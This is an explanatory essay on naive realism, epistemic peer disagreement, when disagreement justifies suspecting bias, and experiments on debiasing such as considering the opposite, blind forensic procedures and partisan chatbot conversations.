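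His political evidence is weaker than the analogy. He relies on the 1979 experiment and accepts the students' own reports that they grew more certain. He also mentions that people who know more science hold more partisan views on scientific questions. But committed partisans may read more about those questions, so this doesn't show that each new fact made them more partisan. Guess and Coppock looked separately at people with extreme attitudes and at those who considered the issue important, and found no backlash among them either. Trapped priors could still exist in a few people with much stronger convictions than ordinary partisans.

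Alexander proposes that researchers first find a reliable way to measure the strength of a person's priors, perhaps from the brain's response to unexpected stimuli, and then see whether any treatment changes it. Researchers could test the idea more directly by giving people several clear pieces of evidence against a belief and recording, after each one, what they thought it showed and how strongly they still held the belief. If the belief is trapped, it should stay as strong as it was or grow stronger, and people should remember the evidence as supporting it. Researchers could also introduce the evidence gradually to some people and all at once to others. If political beliefs work like phobias, the gradual approach should change more minds.

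## When it is reasonable to trust one's own view

A woman who mistakes every playful jump by a dog for an attack should trust her own view of dogs less. But everyone has to trust their own view of most things. A common objection to research on naive realism is that its first tenet just describes having a belief.

If Anna believes that the manager snubbed Tom, she must think that this is true and that anyone who denies it is mistaken. Schwalbe and colleagues grant this, and call the conviction that one's own beliefs reflect reality "somewhat tautological". The philosopher Thomas Kelly makes a similar point with an example that Public Discourse (2023) quotes in a review of his book *Bias*. A student believes the doctrines of his religion but won't say that people with incompatible beliefs are wrong. Kelly calls this position "rationally unstable", because the student's own beliefs imply that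 those people are wrong.

Thinking that one's opponents are mistaken is not in itself an error. But people may still be more certain than their evidence allows, or conclude from the disagreement alone that the other person is biased.

Believing something doesn't require certainty. A historian can believe every sentence in her book and still expect the book to contain mistakes, as David Makinson pointed out in 1965. If she is 95 per cent sure of each of 100 independent claims, she should expect about five to be false, and the chance that all of them are true is about 0.6 per cent. Anna can also think she is right about the manager while knowing that some of her opinions of this kind are wrong. If Ben is mistaken, it may be because he could see only the back of the manager's head.

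Schwalbe and colleagues say the illusion is thinking that preconceptions influence the other side's views but not one's own. They add that one side in a dispute may well have the better evidence, though ratings like those they collected from Trump and Clinton supporters can't show which side does.

### Whether observation is neutral

People who disagree could settle many disputes by looking, if what they observe doesn't depend on what they already believe. Philosophers argued for much of the twentieth century about whether any observation is neutral in this way.

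Even a cautious report may go wrong, because it relies on background knowledge. This applies to Anna's report if she says only that the manager's voice sounded sharp to her, not that the manager spoke sharply. Wilfrid Sellars argued for this view in his 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, which attacks the idea of "the given", meaning something a person knows just by having an experience, without relying on any other knowledge. In his example, John sells ties in a shop that has just installed electric lighting. He says that a tie is green, but when he takes it outside he finds that it is blue. He learns to say, indoors, that the tie only "looks green". To say this, he has to know what it is for something to be green and which light shows colours properly.

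If Sellars is right, every observation report depends partly on background knowledge. But that knowledge need not distort the report, and people with different opinions can still observe the same things. Anyone who knows about the lighting can carry the tie into the street and agree that it is blue. Sellars may also have asked too much of observers by requiring them to know that their reports are reliable. Small children seem to know by looking that the cat is on the bed, though they have no views about when their eyes are reliable.

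Norwood Russell Hanson, in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), asked whether the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler would see the same thing at dawn. Brahe thought the sun went round the earth, so he would see the sun climbing. Kepler thought the earth turned, so he would see the horizon dropping away from a stationary sun. Hanson concluded that seeing is "theory-laden". The example shows that people use theories to understand what they see, but not that the dawn looked different to the two men. They could have agreed that the gap between the sun and the horizon was widening, and measured how fast.

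Thomas Kuhn went further in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), partly because of Bruner and Postman's trick cards. He suggested that scientists who adopt a new theory see different things when they look in the same places. Between 1690 and 1781, for example, astronomers recorded a star at least seventeen times in positions where Uranus must have been. In 1781 William Herschel noticed that it looked unlike a star, but he took it for a comet, and some months passed before anyone suggested it was a planet. The astronomers' beliefs clearly affected what they took the object to be. Yet later astronomers could still use the old recorded positions to work out the planet's orbit, because the two groups agreed about much of what was in the sky.

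Jerry Fodor defended neutral observation in his 1984 paper *Observation Reconsidered*. He pointed to illusions that persist even when people know about them, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Fodor inferred that perception relies on some built-in assumptions but has no access to most of what a person believes. On this view, two scientists with rival theories can look at the same dial and see the same reading.

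Paul Churchland replied in 1988 that people who share built-in assumptions may share a mistake. He also thought perception was more flexible than Fodor allowed. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down gradually learn to get around, and trained musicians hear details in a chord that other people miss. Fodor answered that such changes take long practice, and that nobody comes to hear the structure of a chord just by accepting a theory of music.

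If Fodor is right about the psychology, opponents have common ground, but it may not be accurate. Churchland's examples show that training can change perception, but not that an opinion can. Neither argument settles much for Anna and Ben. Fodor had in mind fairly simple observations, and "she snubbed him" is not one.

### Jill and the angry face

Psychologists disagree about whether an opinion can affect how things look. In a 2012 paper, *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification*, Susanna Siegel asked whether, if it can, the resulting experience could then support the opinion. In her example, Jill believes, without good reason, that Jack is angry with her. When she sees him, her belief makes his neutral face look angry, and she takes this as confirmation. Siegel thinks this is circular. She also mentions early microscope users who believed that sperm cells contained tiny embryos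 and reported seeing them.

The more likely Jack's face is to look angry to Jill even when he is calm, the less its angry look should count as evidence that he is angry. In an invented example, an angry face looks angry to an unprejudiced observer 80 per cent of the time, and a calm face does 10 per cent of the time. An angry look is then eight times as likely if Jack is angry as if he is calm. Jill's belief that he is angry might raise those figures to 95 and 85 per cent, which would make an angry look only about 1.1 times as likely if he is angry. If she was 80 per cent sure that he was angry before she saw his face, its angry look should make her about 82 per cent sure. If she treats her experience like an unprejudiced observer's, she will become about 97 per cent sure.

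A calm look would be more informative. Jill would see one 5 per cent of the time if Jack were angry and 15 per cent if he weren't, so it should lower her confidence that he is angry from 80 to 57 per cent.

But Jill doesn't know that her belief has affected what she sees. Michael Huemer and others hold that if something seems true to a person, that alone gives her some reason to believe it, as long as she has no reason to doubt it. To Jill, Jack's face looks angry just as angry faces normally do, and it is hard to say what else she should believe. Defenders of this view also ask us to imagine someone whose experiences are exactly like ours, except that a demon makes them all false. Her beliefs are wrong, but she seems as reasonable as we are.

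This defends Jill well against a charge of carelessness, but it does less to show that her experience is good evidence, because she can hardly learn whether Jack is angry from a look she would have seen either way. Siegel has to explain why other influences on perception are harmless or even useful. A radiologist's training, for example, may make a tumour stand out in a scan that looks like a grey blur to anyone else, and the training makes her experience better evidence. The difference seems to be that training makes tumours stand out mainly where there are tumours, while Jill's belief makes Jack look angry whether he is or not.

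Anna has less excuse than Jill, because she knows about her quarrel with the manager. Once she has reason to think the quarrel could have made the voice sound sharp, she can no longer rely on how it sounded without some check. The same applies if the quarrel affected only how she interpreted the voice.

### Splitting a restaurant bill

Another person's opinion can serve as a check on your own, but you have to decide how much it should count against yours. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you remember the piano in your childhood home being in the living room, but your sister remembers it in the den. You know she is generally intelligent, so her disagreement gives you good reason to doubt your memory.

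Most of the debate concerns epistemic peers. Kelly (2006) defines them as people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments on a question, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. In an example from Christensen (2007), you and a friend are dividing a restaurant bill in your heads. You have been about equally good at this in the past. You calculate that each share is $43, and she calculates $45. Christensen thinks you should become much less confident in $43 and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

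Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose that each of you is right 95 per cent of the time, that your errors are independent, and that you never make the same mistake. You will disagree in 9.75 per cent of cases:

you are right and she is wrong: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475

she is right and you are wrong: 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475

you are both wrong: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

If you and another person are each right 95 per cent of the time, make errors independently and never give the same wrong answer, then when you disagree, the chance that you are right is 0.0475 / 0.0975, or about 49 per cent. If she has been drinking and is right only 80 per cent of the time, your chance rises to about 79 per cent.

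In that case, you have a reason to favour your own answer that doesn't depend on your sum. Christensen argues in *Disagreement, Question-Begging, and Epistemic Self-Criticism* that people should assess an opponent independently of their own reasoning on the disputed question. Otherwise you could argue that because the answer is $43 and your friend said $45, she must have made the mistake. The rule still lets you dismiss some answers. If she says that each share is $450, more than the whole bill, you can tell she is wrong without relying on your own sum.

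People also know more about their own state of mind than about anyone else's. For instance, you can be fairly sure you are sober and not joking. But Diego Machuca thinks this seldom justifies favouring one's own side in real disputes, because people have limited or inaccurate information about their own reliability and about their opponents. He recommends suspending judgment.

### Whether the evidence still counts

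On the Equal Weight View, you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that this leaves out which of you judged the evidence correctly. Suppose two forecasters study the same charts, which support a 30 per cent chance of rain. One says 30 per cent and the other says 70. If they average their estimates, they both end up at 50, even though the first forecaster read the charts correctly. On Kelly's Total Evidence View, the reasonable response depends on the charts as well as the two opinions, so both forecasters should end up nearer to 30.

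The Equal Weight View looks worse still if both forecasters are careless. Suppose they read the same charts, and one puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent and the other at 90. They split the difference and settle on 80. Kelly objects that, on this view, two unreasonable opinions become a reasonable one just because the forecasters compared them. Some defenders reply that the duty to compromise applies only to people whose opinions were reasonable to begin with. Tal, in *Disagreement and Easy Bootstrapping*, argues that this restriction produces a requirement nobody should follow. Perhaps a better reply is that compromise is the right response to a disagreement but can't repair earlier bad reasoning, such as the forecasters' careless reading of the charts.

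Kelly is surely right that the charts still matter when somebody disagrees about them. But his advice is hard to use, because the forecaster who said 70 also thinks he read the charts correctly, so he will apply the Total Evidence View by staying near 70. The two forecasters would do better to go through the charts again together, just as the diners could get out a calculator. Giving both views equal weight makes most sense when nobody can recheck the evidence.

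Political opponents seldom regard each other as peers. Adam Elga pointed out in 2007 that two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so each thinks the other has often been wrong. Unlike the friends with their history of restaurant bills, they have no agreed record to show which of them is more reliable. Elga's argument explains why they need not give both views equal weight, but it also makes it very easy for each to dismiss the other.

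### Inferring bias from disagreement

In *Bias* (2022), Kelly argues that people are often rationally required to think that those who disagree with them are biased, even if they know nothing about how those people came to their views. He says that bias is typically a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. Suppose you trust your bathroom scales, and a friend's scales show everyone as two kilos heavier than yours do. You have to conclude that hers are biased, even if you know nothing about the springs inside. Similarly, if you think a newspaper is fair and another reader finds every article slanted to the left, you must think that the reader's judgment is off in one direction.

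This argument relies on a pattern, but Anna has only one remark to go on. Kishore (2024), reviewing *Bias*, notes that Kelly counts even a single departure from a norm of objectivity as bias. But to call Ben biased on that basis, Anna would need evidence about how he reached his opinion, and the disagreement alone doesn't provide it.

Even a pattern of errors may not amount to bias. A critical review of Kelly's *Bias* gives the example of a basketball referee who penalises the attacker whenever a defender steps sideways into the attacker's path, though under the rules the foul is the defender's. He makes this mistake equally often for both teams. His errors are systematic, but most people would call him incompetent rather than biased, because he favours neither team. Kelly says that he is sharpening a useful concept, not trying to match everyday usage exactly. That is reasonable, but "biased"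 in his sense is a milder charge than political opponents usually intend, and it doesn't imply self-interest or bad faith.

The friend with the heavier scales can reason the same way about yours. Kelly (2023), in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, uses this to explain why people accused of bias so often answer that the accuser is the biased one. He thinks it also helps explain the bias blind spot, and according to Kishore he finds the psychologists' explanation, naive realism, unsatisfactory. On his account, a person who thought her opinions departed systematically from the truth would already have begun to give them up, so she can hardly find such a bias by looking inward. This seems right about opinions a person currently holds, but it is less clear that it explains why people underrate their bias on a questionnaire. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) acknowledges that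 the credibility of some of his claims depends on further empirical research.

If each side can accuse the other of bias with equal reason, perhaps both should become less confident. Kelly replies that it can matter who is in fact unbiased. He compares the unbiased person to someone who is awake, who can know that she is awake even though a dreamer may also think that she is. On this view, an unbiased person may rely on her own sound judgment of the issue to conclude that her opponent is biased, even though her opponent would call this begging the question.

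Matheson (2024), in *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question*, rejects the comparison, partly because it doesn't take seriously the idea that the demon's victim is as reasonable as we are. The critical review makes a related objection with the example of Truenorth, a man who inherited a reliable sense of direction but has no evidence that he has it. He is blindfolded and spun round at a party and points north ten times out of ten, but nobody tells him the results. The reviewer says he is no more rational in thinking he is pointing north than a lucky guesser would be. Truenorth is an extreme case because he has no reasons at all, while an unbiased person may have weighed the evidence well. But the example does show that someone can be reliable without having grounds to trust themselves. Kelly himself sees a further difficulty, which is that anyone who has read about the bias blind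 spot knows that people who feel unbiased often aren't.

### How much suspicion a disagreement justifies

Disagreement can still be some evidence of bias, and Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much. Suppose that a biased Ben would deny the snub 90 per cent of the time whatever happened, and an unbiased Ben would judge correctly 80 per cent of the time. These invented figures show what Anna should think after he denies it, depending on how sure she was and how much reason she already had to suspect him:

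| Before Ben speaks | Probability that Ben is biased, afterwards | Probability of a snub, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Snub 80%, bias 30% | 55% | 66% |
| Snub 80%, bias 5% | 13% | 54% |
| Snub 100%, bias 30% | 66% | 100% |
| Snub 100%, bias 5% | 19% | 100% |

Anna is right to become more suspicious of Ben in every row. But unless she was certain about the snub, she should also become less sure of it, and much less sure if she had little reason to suspect him beforehand. If she was certain, she changes only her opinion of Ben. Someone who is too sure of her own view will therefore also find too much bias in other people.

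In *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo asked 238 Americans for their opinions on three statements about religion, morality, politics or science. The participants then saw the opinions of 12 invented people on the same statements and rated, among other things, whether each person had considered the facts carefully. Predicting these ratings well required other features of the opinions, such as how extreme they were, as well as the distance between them. This would make sense if people who are surer of themselves infer more bias from the same difference, though someone can also neglect the facts out of laziness.

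Showing that an opponent is biased isn't enough to discount his opinion, since you may be biased too. In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), Scott Alexander points out how easily anyone can find a bias. He says a critic could accuse him of conservative bias because he is a well-off straight white man. Another could no doubt use his education or his friends to accuse him of the opposite. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking biased thinkers (including ourselves)*, concludes that once people realise what it takes to dismiss opponents as biased, and how badly they judge bias, doing so will often be unreasonable. They may then have to become less confident in their own views.

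The reviewer in Public Discourse, who opposes abortion, recalls a colleague asking how he could teach the subject fairly. He asked whether she would wonder the same about a teacher who supported abortion rights. "But that's different," she said. She might have had a good reason, such as complaints from his students or a one-sided reading list. But his opinion alone gave her no more reason to doubt his teaching than her opinion gave him to doubt hers.

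## What helps people allow for their own interpretation

Anna can accept that Ben's opinion alone doesn't prove he is biased and still hear a snub whenever she remembers the meeting. She can also know that she may have misread the manager without knowing how else to read the remark. Psychologists have tried teaching people about naive realism, changing how they weigh evidence, keeping misleading information away from them, and changing what they think of their opponents. Most of the experiments measured how people rated themselves, how they felt about others, or whether they said they would listen. Only a few tested whether people judged facts or evidence better.

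### Teaching people about the bias

Nasie, Bar-Tal and colleagues tested the most direct remedy, telling people what naive realism is, in *Overcoming the Barrier of Narrative Adherence in Conflicts* (2014). In three experiments with Jewish and Palestinian citizens of Israel, some participants read a short description of the bias and others read a neutral text. The description included a warning that the bias leads people to reject information that doesn't fit their views. It didn't mention the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, though one version used Protestants and Catholics in Northern Ireland as an example.

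Participants then said how open they were to the other side's account of the conflict. Among both Jews and Palestinians, hawks who had read about naive realism reported more openness than hawks who had not, but reading about it made no difference among doves. In *Can awareness of psychological biases foster intergroup understanding in intractable conflicts?*, Halperin, Nasie and Pliskin report that hawks who had read about the bias were better than doves at recognising it in themselves, and they think this may be why only hawks were affected. Doves may also have been fairly willing to listen already, which left less room for improvement.

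López-Rodríguez (2021) and her colleagues tried a shorter description, without examples, in the Spanish province of Almería, where many Moroccan immigrants live. Participants, most of them friends and relatives of psychology students, rated their openness to hearing the Moroccan view of integration and their acceptance of cultural differences. On five-point scales, those who had read about naive realism differed from the control group as follows:

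| | Openness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| First study (237 people) | +0.22 (not significant) | +0.26 |
| Second study (234 people) | +0.31 | +0.17 (not significant) |
| Third study (373 people) | no significant difference | +0.30 |

The largest of these effects is only about a third of a standard deviation, and neither outcome improved significantly in all three studies. In the second study, only people with medium or high prejudice against Moroccans became more open, which resembles the result for Israeli hawks. This pattern did not appear in the third study, which was the largest.

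The groups may also have differed from the start. In the first two studies, the control group read nothing, while the researchers excluded people from the other group who had skimmed the description of naive realism or summarised it badly. In the second study, this left 85 people who had read the description and 149 who had not. People patient enough to read a text properly may already be more willing to hear others out. In the third study, the control group read a text too, and the researchers presented the questions as separate studies to make their purpose harder to guess. Guessing is a concern because participants read a criticism of closed minds and then answered questions about how open their own were.

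Participants in the third study also described themselves less flatteringly after reading about naive realism. But they were no less likely to think they analysed reality better than most people, which is close to the belief the text was meant to weaken. People who say they would watch a film about the Moroccan view may also never watch one. The Spanish studies are therefore weak evidence that reading a paragraph about naive realism makes people more tolerant, and they didn't test whether it changes what people take to be true.

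### Learning that introspection can miss a bias

Anna searched her thoughts for resentment, found none and concluded she was being fair. Pronin and Kugler tested whether people would stop making this inference if they learned how little introspection reveals. They gave students an article, supposedly from the journal *Science*, about experiments in which people's behaviour depended on cues they hadn't noticed. Other students read an unrelated article. In what seemed to be a separate study, everyone then judged how prone they were to various biases compared with their classmates. Those who had read the unrelated article thought they were less biased than their classmates, but those who had read about unconscious influences did not.

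Simply warning people about a bias has had mixed success. In her 2009 review of this research, Pronin suggests that people may understand the bias well but assume they would notice if it were affecting them.

The students rated themselves differently, but they may have gone on judging other things exactly as before, and there is some doubt about why their ratings changed. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) point out that these questionnaires typically tell people that a bias is common and then ask how biased the average person is. Participants may repeat what they have just read about people in general, which doesn't require them to judge whether they are biased themselves. In two experiments with 1,057 people, Mandel and colleagues found more support for this explanation than for the introspection illusion. Even when rating themselves,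 people said they had relied more on how people generally behave than on looking inward. If that is right, the article on unconscious influences may have worked just by making clear that it applied to the reader too. Mandel and colleagues did not repeat the teaching experiment, so this is only a possibility.

### Predicting two people's reactions together

*Bias in bias recognition* (Wang and Jeon, 2020) closed the gap between self and others in a different way. Its 1,009 participants read about situations in which two people start with opposite opinions. In one, Steve dislikes a colleague, Sarah, and Bob likes her. Sarah gives $50 to a collection for someone whose house burned down. Half the participants predicted how generous Steve and Bob would each think she had been. The other half imagined being in Steve's place and predicted their own reaction and Bob's.

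A higher score means that a participant expected prior opinions to have more influence. When participants made predictions about Steve and Bob, they gave the person in Steve's position an average of 1.46 across eight such situations and the one in Bob's 1.30. When they took Steve's place themselves, they gave themselves 1.11 and the other person 1.14, which is almost equal.

Wang and Jeon conclude that people came to see less bias in others, not more in themselves. People did see less bias in others, since the score for Bob's position fell from 1.30 to 1.14. It is less certain that they saw no more bias in themselves, because no group in this experiment predicted only their own reactions. Such a group might have claimed even less bias than 1.11.

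Rating oneself and others together can't be enough to produce this result. In Mandel and colleagues' first experiment, 653 people rated themselves and then immediately rated the average respondent, and they still rated themselves as less biased (4.20 versus 4.73 on a seven-point scale). Perhaps it helps to picture a particular person facing the same situation. If so, Anna might do better to imagine herself in Ben's situation than to ask which of them is more biased. That could make her fairer to Ben, but Wang and Jeon's participants predicted reactions to invented events, so nobody knows whether it would improve her judgment of the manager.

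### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments. One tried to reduce biased assimilation in people's ratings of research studies. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have rated the same study the same way if its results had supported the other side. The second instruction reduced the bias more, as did materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. Considering the opposite also worked better than trying to be fair in the other experiment, which looked at how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

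An instruction to be fair does little, probably because most people think they are being fair already. The other instruction gives them something specific to check. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty dismisses a comparison of neighbouring states because the states differ in other ways. She can ask whether she would have raised that objection if the study had found that executions deter murder. If not, she is applying two standards. Anna can likewise ask what she would have thought if a manager she liked had said "let's come back to that" in the same tone.

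People may also give less biased answers without reasoning any better. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways this could happen. People who have thought of an opposite answer may average the two answers, or they may feel less sure and choose a middle answer. This helps if their first answer was too extreme, but it takes them further from the truth if the evidence really is one-sided.

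Later results with similar techniques are mixed. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated a supplier after seeing a high score, which tended to raise their ratings. Considering the opposite lowered some of these ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations and left others unchanged. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, 293 people rated the guilt of an innocent suspect in a police investigation. Telling them to focus on the evidence instead of the suspect, to try to prove themselves wrong, or to do both did not make their ratings more accurate. The researchers think the instructions may have been too brief. The instructions were also vaguer than the 1984 one, because people trying to prove themselves wrong still have to work out what would do so.

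Changing how the evidence is laid out may also help. Intelligence analysts sometimes use a table with competing hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. In a study of 161 people, *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) found that this table did not reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A table with the hypotheses down the side and the evidence across the top did reduce it. Since both tables hold the same information, this result needs repeating before analysts change the tables they use.

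Another promising remedy has failed to replicate. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people's political views became more moderate after they tried to explain, step by step, how a policy would work. Explaining was supposed to show them how little they knew. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports attempts to repeat this with 306, 405 and 343 people, and none of the key effects was statistically significant.

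### Keeping irrelevant information from experts

All these remedies require people to correct themselves, which they may do badly or forget to do. Pronin told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the most effective defence against bias is to limit people's exposure to information that could bias them. For example, covering the names on essays helps a teacher grade fairly even if she doesn't know she has favourites.

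Forensic scientists particularly need to allow for their own interpretation. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues published an experiment with five experienced fingerprint examiners. Each received a pair of prints that they had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague told each examiner that the pair was the one the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, but said to ignore this. Three examiners now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one still called them a match.

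The first result probably exaggerates how easily a story sways an examiner, because it comes from only five people and examiners sometimes change their minds without hearing any story. In a second study, six examiners each looked again at eight pairs of fingerprints they had judged before. They changed their decisions on four of the 24 pairs that came with misleading information, such as a claim that the suspect had confessed, and on two of the 24 that came without it. Even occasional changes matter, though, because a fingerprint can send someone to prison.

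One safeguard is to control what fingerprint examiners learn and when. An examiner first records the features she can find in the print from the crime scene, and only then sees the suspect's. Otherwise she might find a feature in a smudged print because she had just seen it in a clear one. A case manager who knows the whole case gives the examiner only the information she needs, such as the kind of surface the print was on.

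Hiding a confession from a fingerprint examiner prevents it from influencing her report, however confident she is of her own objectivity. This matters because, as Mandel and colleagues note, forensic experts see bias as a problem in other experts but find much less of it in themselves. The confession may be good evidence of guilt, but the court will hear about it separately, and if it has also influenced the fingerprint report, the jury will count it twice. Dror's experiments are evidence of the problem, but they don't measure how many errors this safeguard prevents.

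Anna can't forget her quarrel with the manager, but she could show an outsider a transcript without names and ask how the remark reads. The transcript would leave out the tone of voice and the look on Tom's face. In other disputes, people need more information instead. The videos of the Minneapolis shooting, for example, led some partisans to accept a claim that suited the other side.

### Meeting an opponent who agrees

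People can also have mistaken beliefs about their opponents. In a 2024 study of about 32,000 Americans, Jan Voelkel and colleagues compared 25 short treatments. Correcting people's false beliefs about the other party's supporters was among the most effective at reducing support for undemocratic practices.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) changed such beliefs through conversation. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and discussed it briefly with a chatbot. The researchers used a chatbot so that they could randomly assign its party and whether it agreed with the participant. With human partners, party and agreement are usually linked, since people from the other party tend to disagree.

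The researchers compared the other groups with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion. Talking to a chatbot from the other party that shared their opinion reduced the gap in people's warmth towards the two parties by 5.3 points, from an average of 47.5 before the conversations. It also reduced the perceived gap between the parties on the issue by 9.6 points, from an average of 49.5. Talking to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed had smaller effects (3.1 and 4.6 points), mostly because people felt cooler towards their own party and further from its views. People's own positions did not change noticeably in any group.

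When 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later, almost all the effects had disappeared, including every effect involving opponents. The exception was that people whose own side had disagreed with them still thought their party was further from their views.

The conversations may not have made people's beliefs more accurate, even at first. Because of false polarization, thinking that the other party is closer will often bring people nearer the truth. But the chatbot agreed with whatever the participant had said, including opinions that few real members of the other party hold. Giving people accurate figures about what their opponents believe avoids this problem.

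### Saying it differently

Anna can change what she says to Ben even if her interpretation stays the same. In 2020, Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues studied "conversational receptiveness", which means using words that show a willingness to engage with an opposing view. People can do this by hedging their claims, acknowledging what the other person has said, mentioning points of agreement and describing what is the case more often than what isn't. Anna might say, "I agree we were short of time, and I may have misread it, but I thought Tom looked hurt."

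In discussions of controversial policies, government executives thought more highly of partners who came across as receptive. It made no difference how receptive the partners thought they had been, so people seem to be poor judges of how they sound. On Wikipedia, editors who wrote more receptively received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them, though the more receptive editors may also have been more agreeable in other ways. In an experiment, people who followed the advice struck their opponents as more persuasive and better to work with.

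People can find a message persuasive without changing their minds, and they can learn to write "I may have misread it" without believing it. But if Anna says this to Ben, he has less reason to defend the manager and may tell her what he noticed from his side of the table.
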